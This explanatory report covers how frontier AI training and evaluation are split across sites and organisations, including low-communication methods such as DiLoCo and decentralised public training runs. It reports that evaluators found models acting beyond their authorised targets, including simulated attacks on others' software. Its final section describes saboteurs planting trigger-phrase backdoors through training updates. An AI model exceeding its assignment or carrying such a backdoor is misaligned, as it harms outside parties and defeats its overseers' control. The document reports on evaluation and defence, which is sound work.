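# Coordination across sites and organisations in the training and evaluation of frontier AI models

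## What is divided between sites and organisations, and why?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They are developed by a small number of companies, usually called labs, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Few if any labs do all the work themselves. Training a model takes many thousands of specialised chips, often housed in another firm's buildings. Outside suppliers provide some of the data, and other companies, non-profit organisations and state institutes may test the model before release. Coordination therefore involves the technical problem of making machines in different places work on one model and the institutional problem of relying on work done by others.

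Work divided between sites or organisations can fail because the parties misunderstand one another, even when they want the same thing. It can also fail because one party benefits from something the other would refuse if it knew about it. Clearer instructions may fix the first problem but do little to prevent the second.

### One model, from pre-training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and enough is public to follow it through the whole process. The process starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, images and other material. At each step the chips compute a gradient, a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run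 so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at its Stargate site in Texas.

That is presumably the Abilene site, which Oracle's cloud division built. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) lists it, along with Microsoft's Fairwater data centres, among the places where the lab trains frontier models. The chips there are Nvidia's, and OpenAI worked with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia to develop the network protocol that links them.

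According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which relies on reporting by The Information, OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres but found that lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. At a later campus in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI controls the design, including the grouping of the chips, the cooling and the power systems, while SB Energy builds and operates the campus. OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy.

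The data came from many more hands. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU AI Act, lists:

- the lab's own web crawler and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages;
- content partners, and private datasets from other third parties;
- users of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings;
- synthetic data, which earlier OpenAI models and some third-party models generated;
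- vendors and experienced professionals, who created examples of real tasks.

The text alone ran to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI named none of the private suppliers.

In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A task with automatic scoring is called an RL environment, and a lab can write its own environments or buy them. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) reports that Google put more computing power into this stage and used more varied and complex environments, including ones that require several steps and tool use. As a lab comes to depend more on such environments, it matters more who wrote them and how carefully.

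Testing begins inside the lab. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report that accompanies the release, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, followed by internal and external attempts to break the model's safeguards. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety claims, do part of this work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research among those evaluating Astra. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation ran the model on its puzzle benchmark. Evaluation companies do similar work for a fee; Anthropic has used Irregular for cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then sold Astra through its own products and, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

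### Why training spreads over several sites

One site, meaning a data centre or a group of adjoining ones, can host one stage of this process while another site hosts the next. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network between its Fairwater sites that moves pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to wherever chips are free. Splitting a single run between sites is harder, because the parts have to exchange results while they work.

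Labs consider splitting training across sites mainly because electricity is hard to get. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that, if trends continue, training clusters could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. A request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to sign very large contracts with young AI companies, which might go bankrupt and leave new lines unused. Building several smaller sites near existing power plants avoids some of these problems, and connecting them adds little to the total cost. Epoch AI estimated that the network for a hypothetical training run across 23 sites would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres.

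Microsoft gives much the same reason for linking a site in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that land and power made it necessary to spread the work. Cooling and floor space also set limits. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes Google's Virgo network, introduced in 2026 for workloads too large for a single data centre.

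Companies still have good reasons to keep a run at one site. Each additional long link can break, and building in several states requires several sets of permits. Epoch AI expects companies to fill the largest single campuses they can get and to split runs only when they have no other option. Astra fits that expectation, since OpenAI's largest run used one site.

### Which labs train across sites

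Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, is the early public example of training across data centres. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) describes training it on a large fleet of Google's own chips, called TPUs, in multiple data centres. The chips were arranged in groups of 4,096, and each group divided a copy of the model among its chips. Google used data parallelism between groups, meaning that each group processed different data and combined its updates with those of the others. A single program controlled all the groups and kept them in step. Google reported that the largest job spent 97% of its elapsed time on useful new steps.

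Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run covered "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Besides space and power, he gave resilience as a reason, because if one site has a power problem, the others can carry on.

For Gemini 2.5, in 2025, Google again joined groups of chips, now 8,960 each, across multiple data centres. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) repeats this description, and Gemini 2.5 remains the best-documented recent case. The distance between the buildings is less clear. Epoch AI describes them as nearby, which on a strict reading could make them one site. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) mapped a cluster of Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 to 50 miles apart. "Multiple data centres" can therefore mean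 anything from neighbouring halls to buildings in different states.

The evidence for the other labs is weaker. OpenAI has confirmed that it joined several clusters to train GPT-4.5, an earlier model, but those clusters may have been close together. Microsoft says that its linked Fairwater sites can work on a single training job and serve both OpenAI and its own researchers, but its announcement doesn't identify a finished model trained across them. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, was already carrying out plans to train across campuses. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* adds that Anthropic uses both Google's and Amazon's chips. This shows that Anthropic depends on two suppliers but doesn't establish whether any single training run spanned two sites. The xAI and Meta projects that Epoch AI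 discusses are large individual ones, such as xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

### Why testing goes to outsiders

Labs divide up testing partly because it requires outside expertise, and power and land have little to do with it. Judging whether a model can break into a well-defended computer, or help somebody make a pathogen, takes specialists whom a lab may not employ. OpenAI had both outside experts and its own staff assess Astra's hacking ability.

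Independence is another reason to divide evaluation between organisations, since a company that sells a model has reason to present it favourably. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Futurum Group's summary, AISI found that Astra still took actions outside its assignment in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks through other people's software, even when the testers had spelled out the limits. Both results can be right because the tests differed, but someone who read only OpenAI's figure would have formed too favourable a view of Astra.

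State institutes also have the advantage of access to classified knowledge, such as how hostile states conduct cyberattacks, which a company cannot simply acquire by hiring. Because this knowledge is classified, an institute may be unable to tell the lab exactly why a result worries it.

### Distance, contract and rivalry

Each division of the work creates a boundary, and what can cross it depends on who stands on either side.

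When one company owns both sites, distance divides them. Code, logs and fault reports move freely because nobody has a reason to withhold them, but moving large volumes of data quickly is difficult. By Patel and colleagues' figures, light in a fibre takes about 43 milliseconds to travel from the US east coast to the west coast and back, and chips that work in sync must wait for it. One response is low-communication training, in which sites work alone for many training steps between exchanges.

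Common ownership lets one program monitor every machine in a training run, which is how Google catches faulty chips. A damaged chip sometimes returns wrong numbers without triggering an alarm. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the controlling program repeated any step that looked suspicious and compared intermediate results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. The system usually found the faulty chip within minutes.

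A contract between partners lets through what the parties agreed to exchange: computing time, datasets, access to a model, a test report. Trade secrets stay behind, sometimes at a cost to both. Patel and colleagues write that when OpenAI and others tell hardware makers about faults in training, they keep the description vague so as not to give away their methods. The supplier must then repair a problem that its customer will not fully describe. More generally, each party knows some things at first hand and has to take others on trust:

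| Party | Knows at first hand | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | The model, its training record, internal test results | The care that suppliers took over data and rented machines |
| Owner of the data centre | The condition of the machines and who can touch them | What the tenant is computing |
| Supplier of data or RL environments | How its staff made and checked the material, and who else bought it | What use the lab makes of it |
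| Third-party evaluator | Its own tests and their weak points | That the model under test is the one the lab will release |
| State institute | Its own tests and classified knowledge of threats | The lab's account of how it trained the model |

Whatever a company chooses to publish or sell passes most easily to its rivals. OpenAI released its network protocol as an open specification, which the competing chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia helped to write. All of them gain if large networks work better. Companies share training methods less readily. Patel and colleagues found that labs had effectively stopped publishing how they keep large runs going when machines fail.

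Many pairs of firms are both partners and rivals. Fairwater serves both OpenAI and Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team. Anthropic trains Claude on chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. A host that can see when its tenant starts a very large run learns something about a competitor, even if no one intended to share that information.

### Incentives, and failures without them

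One problem that can arise at these boundaries is what economists call hidden information, where one party knows something that the party relying on it cannot observe. For example, a supplier might sell a lab 1,000 RL environments knowing that 50 of them have wrong answer keys. The lab would then pay for all 1,000 as if they were good, and train its model on the faulty ones too.

Hidden action is conduct that the other party cannot observe. New chips fail most often early in their life, so a careful operator runs them under heavy load for a while before renting them out. Patel and colleagues report that a significant share of the smaller cloud companies skimp on this testing because they earn no rent while it runs. A customer who receives a working machine cannot tell how long the company tested it.

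An external cost falls on somebody outside the deal. For example, a lab and an evaluator might save a week by not checking whether a test machine is cut off from the internet. If a model then damages someone else's server, the server's owner bears the cost, although only the lab and the evaluator benefited from skipping the check.

Coordination can fail even between teams in the same company that want the same result, such as OpenAI's operations staff and its training teams. Before the new protocol, operations staff had to take great care when restarting a network switch, because a single network failure could crash a training job. OpenAI then made the network tolerate such interruptions, which can be safer than relying on staff to tell each other about every restart. During a recent run, its staff restarted four switches without coordinating with the training teams.

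Coordination is harder to arrange between organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular stood to gain when tests of Anthropic's models reached the real systems of three outside organisations in 2026. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies that left test machines with live internet access, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

Such a failure can be classed as a communication problem if it would not have happened had each side known everything the other knew, and if neither side had a reason to keep quiet. By that test, and on Anthropic's own account, this was a misunderstanding. But incentives may have affected how much either company was willing to spend on checking beforehand, when most of the damage from a mistake would fall on somebody else.

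## How can one model be trained at several sites at once?

If two sites trained their own copies of a model for months without exchanging anything, they would produce two different models, even if one company owned both sites. To train a single model, the sites have to combine their work during training. Methods differ mainly in how often the sites do this and in what happens when one site is late.

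### Training in lockstep

The standard method is synchronous data parallelism, which Google used to train Gemini across data centres. All sites start with identical copies of the model, and each training step then runs as follows:

1. The software divides a batch of training data among the sites.
2. Each site runs its share of the data through its copy and computes a gradient.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
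4. Each site applies the averaged gradient to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

The result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. The method's main advantage is therefore that a lab can add sites without changing how the model learns.

The average needs a contribution from every site, so no site can start the next step until the slowest one has finished. If three sites finish in 5 seconds and a fourth takes 6, the three faster sites sit idle for one second. Engineers call the slow site a straggler.

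A slow link between sites can also delay all of them. Sites often average their gradients with a ring all-reduce, in which each site passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbour until every site has the full average. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exchange runs only as fast as its slowest link, and that one failed link can abort it and force the sites to try again.

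### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive, and over long distances it depends mostly on the length of the cable. By Epoch AI's figures, a signal takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, or about 24 milliseconds over 4,800 km. Adding parallel cables doesn't shorten that time. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. It determines how long a site takes to send a whole gradient, and a company can buy more of it.

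An illustrative example shows which limit matters more for a large model on an ordinary link. A model with 12 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, makes an update of 24 gigabytes. A link of 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) needs about 38 seconds to carry it. Suppose that one training step takes 5 seconds of computing:

| Sites exchange updates after | Computing | Sending | Share of time spent computing |
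|---|---|---|---|
| every step | 5 s | 38 s | 12% |
| every 100 steps | 500 s | 38 s | 93% |
| every 500 steps | 2,500 s | 38 s | 98% |

The example assumes that each site sends one full, uncompressed copy of the update and that computing stops during sending. In a ring of four sites, each site would send one and a half copies, which lowers the first two results to about 8% and 90%. Latency hardly matters, because the 43-millisecond round trip between the coasts is about a thousandth of the sending time.

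Home internet connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts typical upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the largest model that could synchronise in under ten minutes would have about 600 million parameters.

A company can respond by buying much faster links or by exchanging updates less often. Low-communication training takes the second course.

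### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets each site train alone for many steps and then combines the results. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training on phones and other devices without collecting their data. Let *w* be the shared weights (another name for the model's parameters), *k* the number of sites and *H* the number of steps between exchanges. One round then has four parts:

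1. Each site *i* starts from the shared weights, *w*ᵢ = *w*, and takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data, which change *w*ᵢ.
2. It computes the difference from where it started: Δᵢ = *w* − *w*ᵢ.
3. The sites average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / *k*.
4. An outer optimiser updates a momentum term, *m* ← μ*m* + Δ, and then the shared weights, *w* ← *w* − η(Δ + μ*m*).

The outer optimiser uses Δ as if it were a gradient, although Δ sums hundreds of steps. The momentum *m* keeps part of the movement from earlier rounds, so the outer steps grow larger in directions in which the sites keep moving. The settings that worked best were η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

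Suppose a single weight starts at 10, with no momentum yet, and one site moves it to 8 while another moves it to 6. The decreases are 2 and 4, which average 3, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 7. DiLoCo sets it to 10 − 0.7 × (3 + 0.9 × 3), or about 6, which is further in the direction both sites moved it. Douillard, Feng and colleagues also tried an outer step without momentum and found that it performed poorly.

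The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model of 150 million parameters on eight workers, each standing for a site, which communicated every 500 steps. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.02 with DiLoCo and 15.30 with lockstep training that used the same amount of data and computing. DiLoCo needed 500 times less communication. The result held even though each worker's data covered a different mix of subjects.

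Lockstep training on one worker did better still, at 14.72, with the same total computing spread over eight times as many steps, but it took eight times as long. Working in parallel therefore meant that the model learned less from the same amount of computing, and DiLoCo reduced this shortfall but did not eliminate it.

Lengthening the interval between synchronisations from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, adding workers beyond eight helped little, and the largest model had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the leading models of the time.

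### Smaller and steadier exchanges

With DiLoCo, sites exchange data less often, but each exchange is as large as before. The link between sites is idle for most of each round, then carries the whole model while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to the method.

The first change was to divide the model into fragments and exchange them at different times. With two fragments and *H* = 100, the sites might exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 local steps between exchanges, but the sites never send the whole model at once.

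Sites also continue training while a fragment travels. The merged fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives, so each site blends it with its own newer version. A delay of up to ten steps increased the model's prediction error by less than 0.2%. The sites also send each number in the update using 4 bits instead of 32, which had no visible effect on quality.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, these changes cut the data exchanged from 4,418 terabytes to 11, with the same final error. The researchers estimate that training over a 1 Gbps connection would take about 9 hours instead of 1,097. These tests used only two replicas of the model.

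Larger models may even need less bandwidth. As a model grows, computing time increases faster than the amount of data to send, which leaves more time to send the data while the chips are computing. In a simulation of a model with 100 billion parameters, lockstep training needed about 300 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbps. The simulation did not include the network inside each site.

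*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) extended the overlap so that an exchange can run through a whole round of local steps. Each site makes the delayed average less stale by updating it with its own latest contribution.

A lab also needs to know whether results from small models hold for large ones. Scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from a model's size and its training data, let a lab test a method with little compute before committing a large run to it. Charles and colleagues worked out such laws for DiLoCo in 2025. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that they observed DiLoCo's performance improving predictably with larger models, larger batches and more data. With exchanges every 100 steps, Streaming DiLoCo was slightly worse than lockstep training on the smallest models but improved slightly faster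 as they grew, up to 4 billion parameters.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still required every site to take part in each exchange, so one failed site could hold up all the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removed that requirement in April 2026.

Its system divides the chips into independent groups called learners. Each learner holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data without waiting for the others. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. The main experiments split the model into 24 fragments. At every step the syncer collected one fragment from the available learners, merged their versions and sent the result back while they continued training.

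The syncer can proceed with a minimum number of learners, which the team usually set to one. If time allows, it waits briefly for others, but only as long as the wait overlaps with the learners' own computing. When it merges the versions, it gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update.

#### How a failed learner rejoins

After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly old weights, and the normal flow of fragments brings it up to date. A learner that has been away longer, or a new one, goes through a recovery procedure:

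1. It connects to the syncer and waits for the next merged fragment, which carries a stamp showing how far training has progressed.
2. It sends that stamp to a healthy learner and asks for a copy of its weights and the internal state of its optimiser.
3. The healthy learner continues training until it has received the same stamp from the syncer, and then sends the copy in the background.
4. The returning learner stores all fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them once it has the copy.

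The stamp ensures that no update is missing from both the copy and the stored fragments. The team also limited recovery time so that a returning learner is never more out of date than an ordinary one could be.

#### Simulated failures

The team tested the system by injecting failures, a practice known as chaos engineering. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. No such cluster was available, so they trained on thousands of real chips and removed part of each batch in proportion to the number of chips that would have failed.

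The main measure was goodput, the share of the chips' time spent on useful training steps. The comparison included a simpler form of lockstep training, which stops when a chip fails, and an elastic form, which drops the affected group of chips, reorganises within tens of seconds and continues with the rest.

| Simulated chips | Lockstep | Elastic lockstep | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
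| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares its method's 88% with a baseline of 27%. But Google already used elastic training for Gemini 2.5, so elastic training's 58% is the fairer baseline. At the scale of that comparison, the advantage is still large, at 30 percentage points, though it depends on a failure rate that the team chose arbitrarily. At 150,000 chips, the advantage shrinks to 10 points.

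The failures did little harm to the trained models. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained through the simulated failures of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.6% on image benchmarks. Lockstep training without failures gave 70.1% and 58.7%. After further training on tasks, the two models differed on some skills. The model trained through failures scored higher than the lockstep one at school mathematics (28.7 against 23.8) and lower on a test of knowledge (18.3 against 21.4).

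#### The run over four regions

The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners physically spread across the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Douillard gives the bandwidth between the regions as 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centres can supply.

The illustrative example above suggests why this was enough. When a 24-gigabyte update is split into 24 fragments, each fragment is 1 gigabyte and takes 1.6 seconds to send at 5 Gbps or 4 seconds at 2 Gbps. Either transfer fits within a 5-second training step, so the chips do not have to wait for it.

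Douillard reports that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The paper's baseline was lockstep training over the same scattered sites and the same minimal links, which was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team called this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large lockstep run would reserve more bandwidth. The scattered run was about as fast as a Decoupled DiLoCo run at a single site. The experiment therefore showed that distance need not slow training down, not that spreading a run over four regions makes it 20 times faster than keeping it in one place.

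### Slow, disconnected and faulty machines

Hardware and network faults involve no conflict of interest, so better engineering alone can reduce them.

Learners on slower hardware fall behind even when nothing is broken. Decoupled DiLoCo ran four learners on one generation of Google's chips and four on another, so that the slowest ran 18% behind the fastest, and then added random variation in speed. When every exchange waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. Proceeding as soon as one learner was ready raised this to 100%, but the model's average on image benchmarks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. With the short waiting period, the chips stayed fully busy and the average recovered to 37.0%.

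This tolerance lets a company use chips that are free for only part of the day. In one test, the team started with four learners and temporarily increased the number to 16. Training took 38% less time than with four learners throughout. Lockstep training, which had to pause to copy the model to the new chips and then exchange gradients over slower links, saved only 20%.

Lost connections matter less when sites can keep working without an update. Douillard, Feng and colleagues simulated lost connections in the original DiLoCo paper by randomly discarding workers' contributions. Perplexity rose by only 2.1% when half of all contributions were discarded and the workers had very different data.

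Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research went further and replaced part of the global exchange with gossip, in which sites average their results in random pairs. With eight sites, one round of pairing removes, on average, more than half of the difference between the copies of the model, measured as squared distance from their mean. If a link fails, the copies at two sites differ more for a while, but the other sites can finish averaging. The sites can also average their weights globally in the background while they train. On models with up to a billion parameters, the chips spent much more of their time computing than under DiLoCo, and the models learned about as well. But the copies are no longer identical after each round, so the method has to keep the differences small enough for training to remain stable.

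Silent data corruption is harder to handle, because a damaged chip that returns wrong numbers still appears to be working and the syncer keeps counting its contributions. The simulated failures used to test Decoupled DiLoCo removed or slowed chips but did not make them return wrong results. The tests therefore do not show how well the system would cope with this fault, which Google has found in its real training runs.

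In lockstep training, a wrong gradient reaches every copy of the model at the next step. Under DiLoCo, the error stays at one site until the next exchange, and with eight equally weighted sites only an eighth of it enters the average. But hundreds of steps may have passed by then, so engineers have to check much more computation to find the faulty chip. For Gemini 2.5, Google repeated suspicious steps and compared the results. This is harder when learners run at their own pace, because the outcome depends on which messages arrived first. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore records the order of events so that engineers can replay a run exactly. Engineers also cannot tell from averaging alone whether a chip is broken or a participant is sending false results on purpose, which matters once the sites have different owners.

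### Could a lockstep run span many sites?

Low-communication training can run over slow links. Epoch AI examined the opposite approach, in which a single owner keeps the sites synchronised and pays for a network fast enough to do so. Its hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run uses about 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of fibre. Each site is near an existing gas power plant in the eastern United States.

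The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token. Epoch AI estimated that such a model could learn efficiently from batches of 1.1 billion tokens and the cluster would process each batch in about 5 seconds. It allowed an exchange to take at most 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, so that a 100-day run would take at most 5 days longer.

Latency uses 24 of those milliseconds. Sending the gradient, about 144 terabytes, takes another 190 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits per second. This bandwidth is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and more than a million times the 5 Gbps of the illustrative example. Most of the $410 million that Epoch AI estimated for the network would go on burying the cables along highways, at about $53,000 per kilometre. The fibre would add $6,700 per kilometre, and switches at the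 sites would cost $120 million in all. The chips would cost about $150 billion.

Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Nvidia tested a similar form of training at a smaller scale, with a 340-billion-parameter model split between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

The estimate is sensitive to batch size. DeepSeek-V3, a large model whose developers published its batch size, used at most 63 million tokens per batch, about a seventeenth of Epoch AI's figure. If the hypothetical model needed batches half as large as assumed, each step would take 2.5 seconds and the same exchange would add about 9% to the training time. The owner could buy more bandwidth, but that would not remove the 24 milliseconds of latency.

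Epoch AI also assumed that engineers had already solved coordination within each site. At the failure rate in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper, a run on 3.7 million chips would have a failure about every 9 seconds, and lockstep training would lose much of its time to these failures. A single campus with as many chips would have the same problem, so failures are a reason to divide a run into independent learners even where bandwidth is plentiful.

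### Why labs still prefer large single sites

The network is comparatively cheap, so the main obstacles must lie elsewhere. Epoch AI points to fragile links, extra permits and the more complex software needed to save, schedule and synchronise a run across many sites.

A single large site also makes it easier to change training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works within a single site, but a future method that needs constant, heavy communication might not work across distant sites. A company that has built 23 small sites couldn't easily switch to such a method. Current trends favour spreading training across sites, since generating synthetic data and running reinforcement learning tasks need less communication than pre-training, but another advance could reverse these trends.

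Low-communication training, which would reduce the need for fast links, has less of a track record. The largest experiment described here trained a model with 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the models Epoch AI has in mind. Decoupled DiLoCo's small test model also did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight, although the team expects larger models and more data to help. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues think that lockstep training at one site dominates partly out of habit, since thousands of researchers have tuned it for years. They may be right, but that tuning gives a lab about to spend billions of dollars on a run a good reason to keep using the method.

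Power supply could still lead developers to split training across several sites. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they reduced their consumption for 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered, which favours many smaller sites. Spreading a large run across them may also make it harder for outsiders to notice. Some developers still plan to concentrate power at one site. Crusoe, which builds data centres, designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to prefer a network of sites once a cluster needs more than 10 gigawatts.

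## Can participants who do not trust one another train a model together?

When the sites in a training run belong to different owners, some participants may want payment without doing the work, and others may want to damage the model. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send arbitrary or deliberately false results.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several sites, as Google did for Gemini, and "decentralised" when many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator. They found that no project had yet become fully decentralised. The public runs come close to varying degrees, but the organiser of each open run kept control of some essential part.

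### The public runs

Prime Intellect, a start-up, began with participants it had approved. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says that 30 companies and individuals lent the company machines over 42 days in late 2024. Up to 14 nodes on three continents, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, used DiLoCo and exchanged updates about every 38 minutes. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all the nodes were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world. When 4 of 12 nodes suddenly dropped out together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

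Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in 2025 with reinforcement learning, in which some machines can generate attempts at tasks while others use the scored attempts to update the model. It let anyone generate attempts but kept the updating on a cluster it trusted (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing nodes. The outside machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted cluster.

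Nous Research, another start-up, pre-trained a model called Consilience on its Psyche network with approved participants. Covenant AI then opened pre-training to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants on the company's Templar network computed for 20 minutes at a time, then needed only 70 seconds to exchange updates, which they had compressed more than 146-fold.

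Pluralis Research lowered the hardware requirement further. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. They split the model into seven consecutive stages so each contributor had to hold only one stage. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times.

| Pre-training run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations |
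|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 approved suppliers | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to all | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 nodes, open to all | 2.6 × 10²² |

The last column applies a common rule of thumb, that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

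Lidin and colleagues tested three of these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, INTELLECT-1 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6% but did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. The models learned from different data, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. The evidence from Pluralis-8B is cleaner because Avraham and colleagues compared it with a reference run in a data centre. Its prediction error ended up only slightly higher, but the Pluralis-8B run processed only 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have.

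INTELLECT-2's developers started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and reported an improvement. Kryś and colleagues cite a later comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, but they note that the cause may be reinforcement learning generally rather than the use of outside machines.

### How far below the frontier?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still in training at the time, falls within that range, so its completion did not narrow the gap. The gap with the newest models is probably wider, since the computing used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year.

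The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, faster than the compute used in frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because the organisers would have to attract an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, which simulated proteins and is the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough capacity at its peak to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a 100-day run. That would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation, but not one of today's leading models.

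The chips for a shared training run exist. Epoch AI estimates that the world has AI hardware equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that each of the largest data centres holds less than 2% of it. But the chips' owners would need a reason to lend them, and the other participants would need a reason to trust the results.

### Ways to cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to free-ride, which means sharing in the benefits of joint work without doing one's share of it. Free-riding can be subtle. For example, a participant in INTELLECT-2 could have generated answers with a smaller model, cut answers short, or chosen only easy questions.

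Copying another participant's update is also a form of free-riding. On Templar's network, participants upload their updates to online storage that the others can read, so a copier needs hardly any computing power. The copied update may be good, but the network pays two participants for the same work.

A saboteur sends harmful updates on purpose. These may make the model worse or teach it to behave badly when its input contains a particular phrase. Payment matters little to someone who wants to damage the model, so rules that discourage free-riding may not stop sabotage.

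Finally, a participant can leak the weights. This matters to a project that aims to repay its contributors by charging for use of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) argues that such repayment is impossible if every participant can take the full model and profit from it independently. Leaks do not threaten projects such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, which publish their models.

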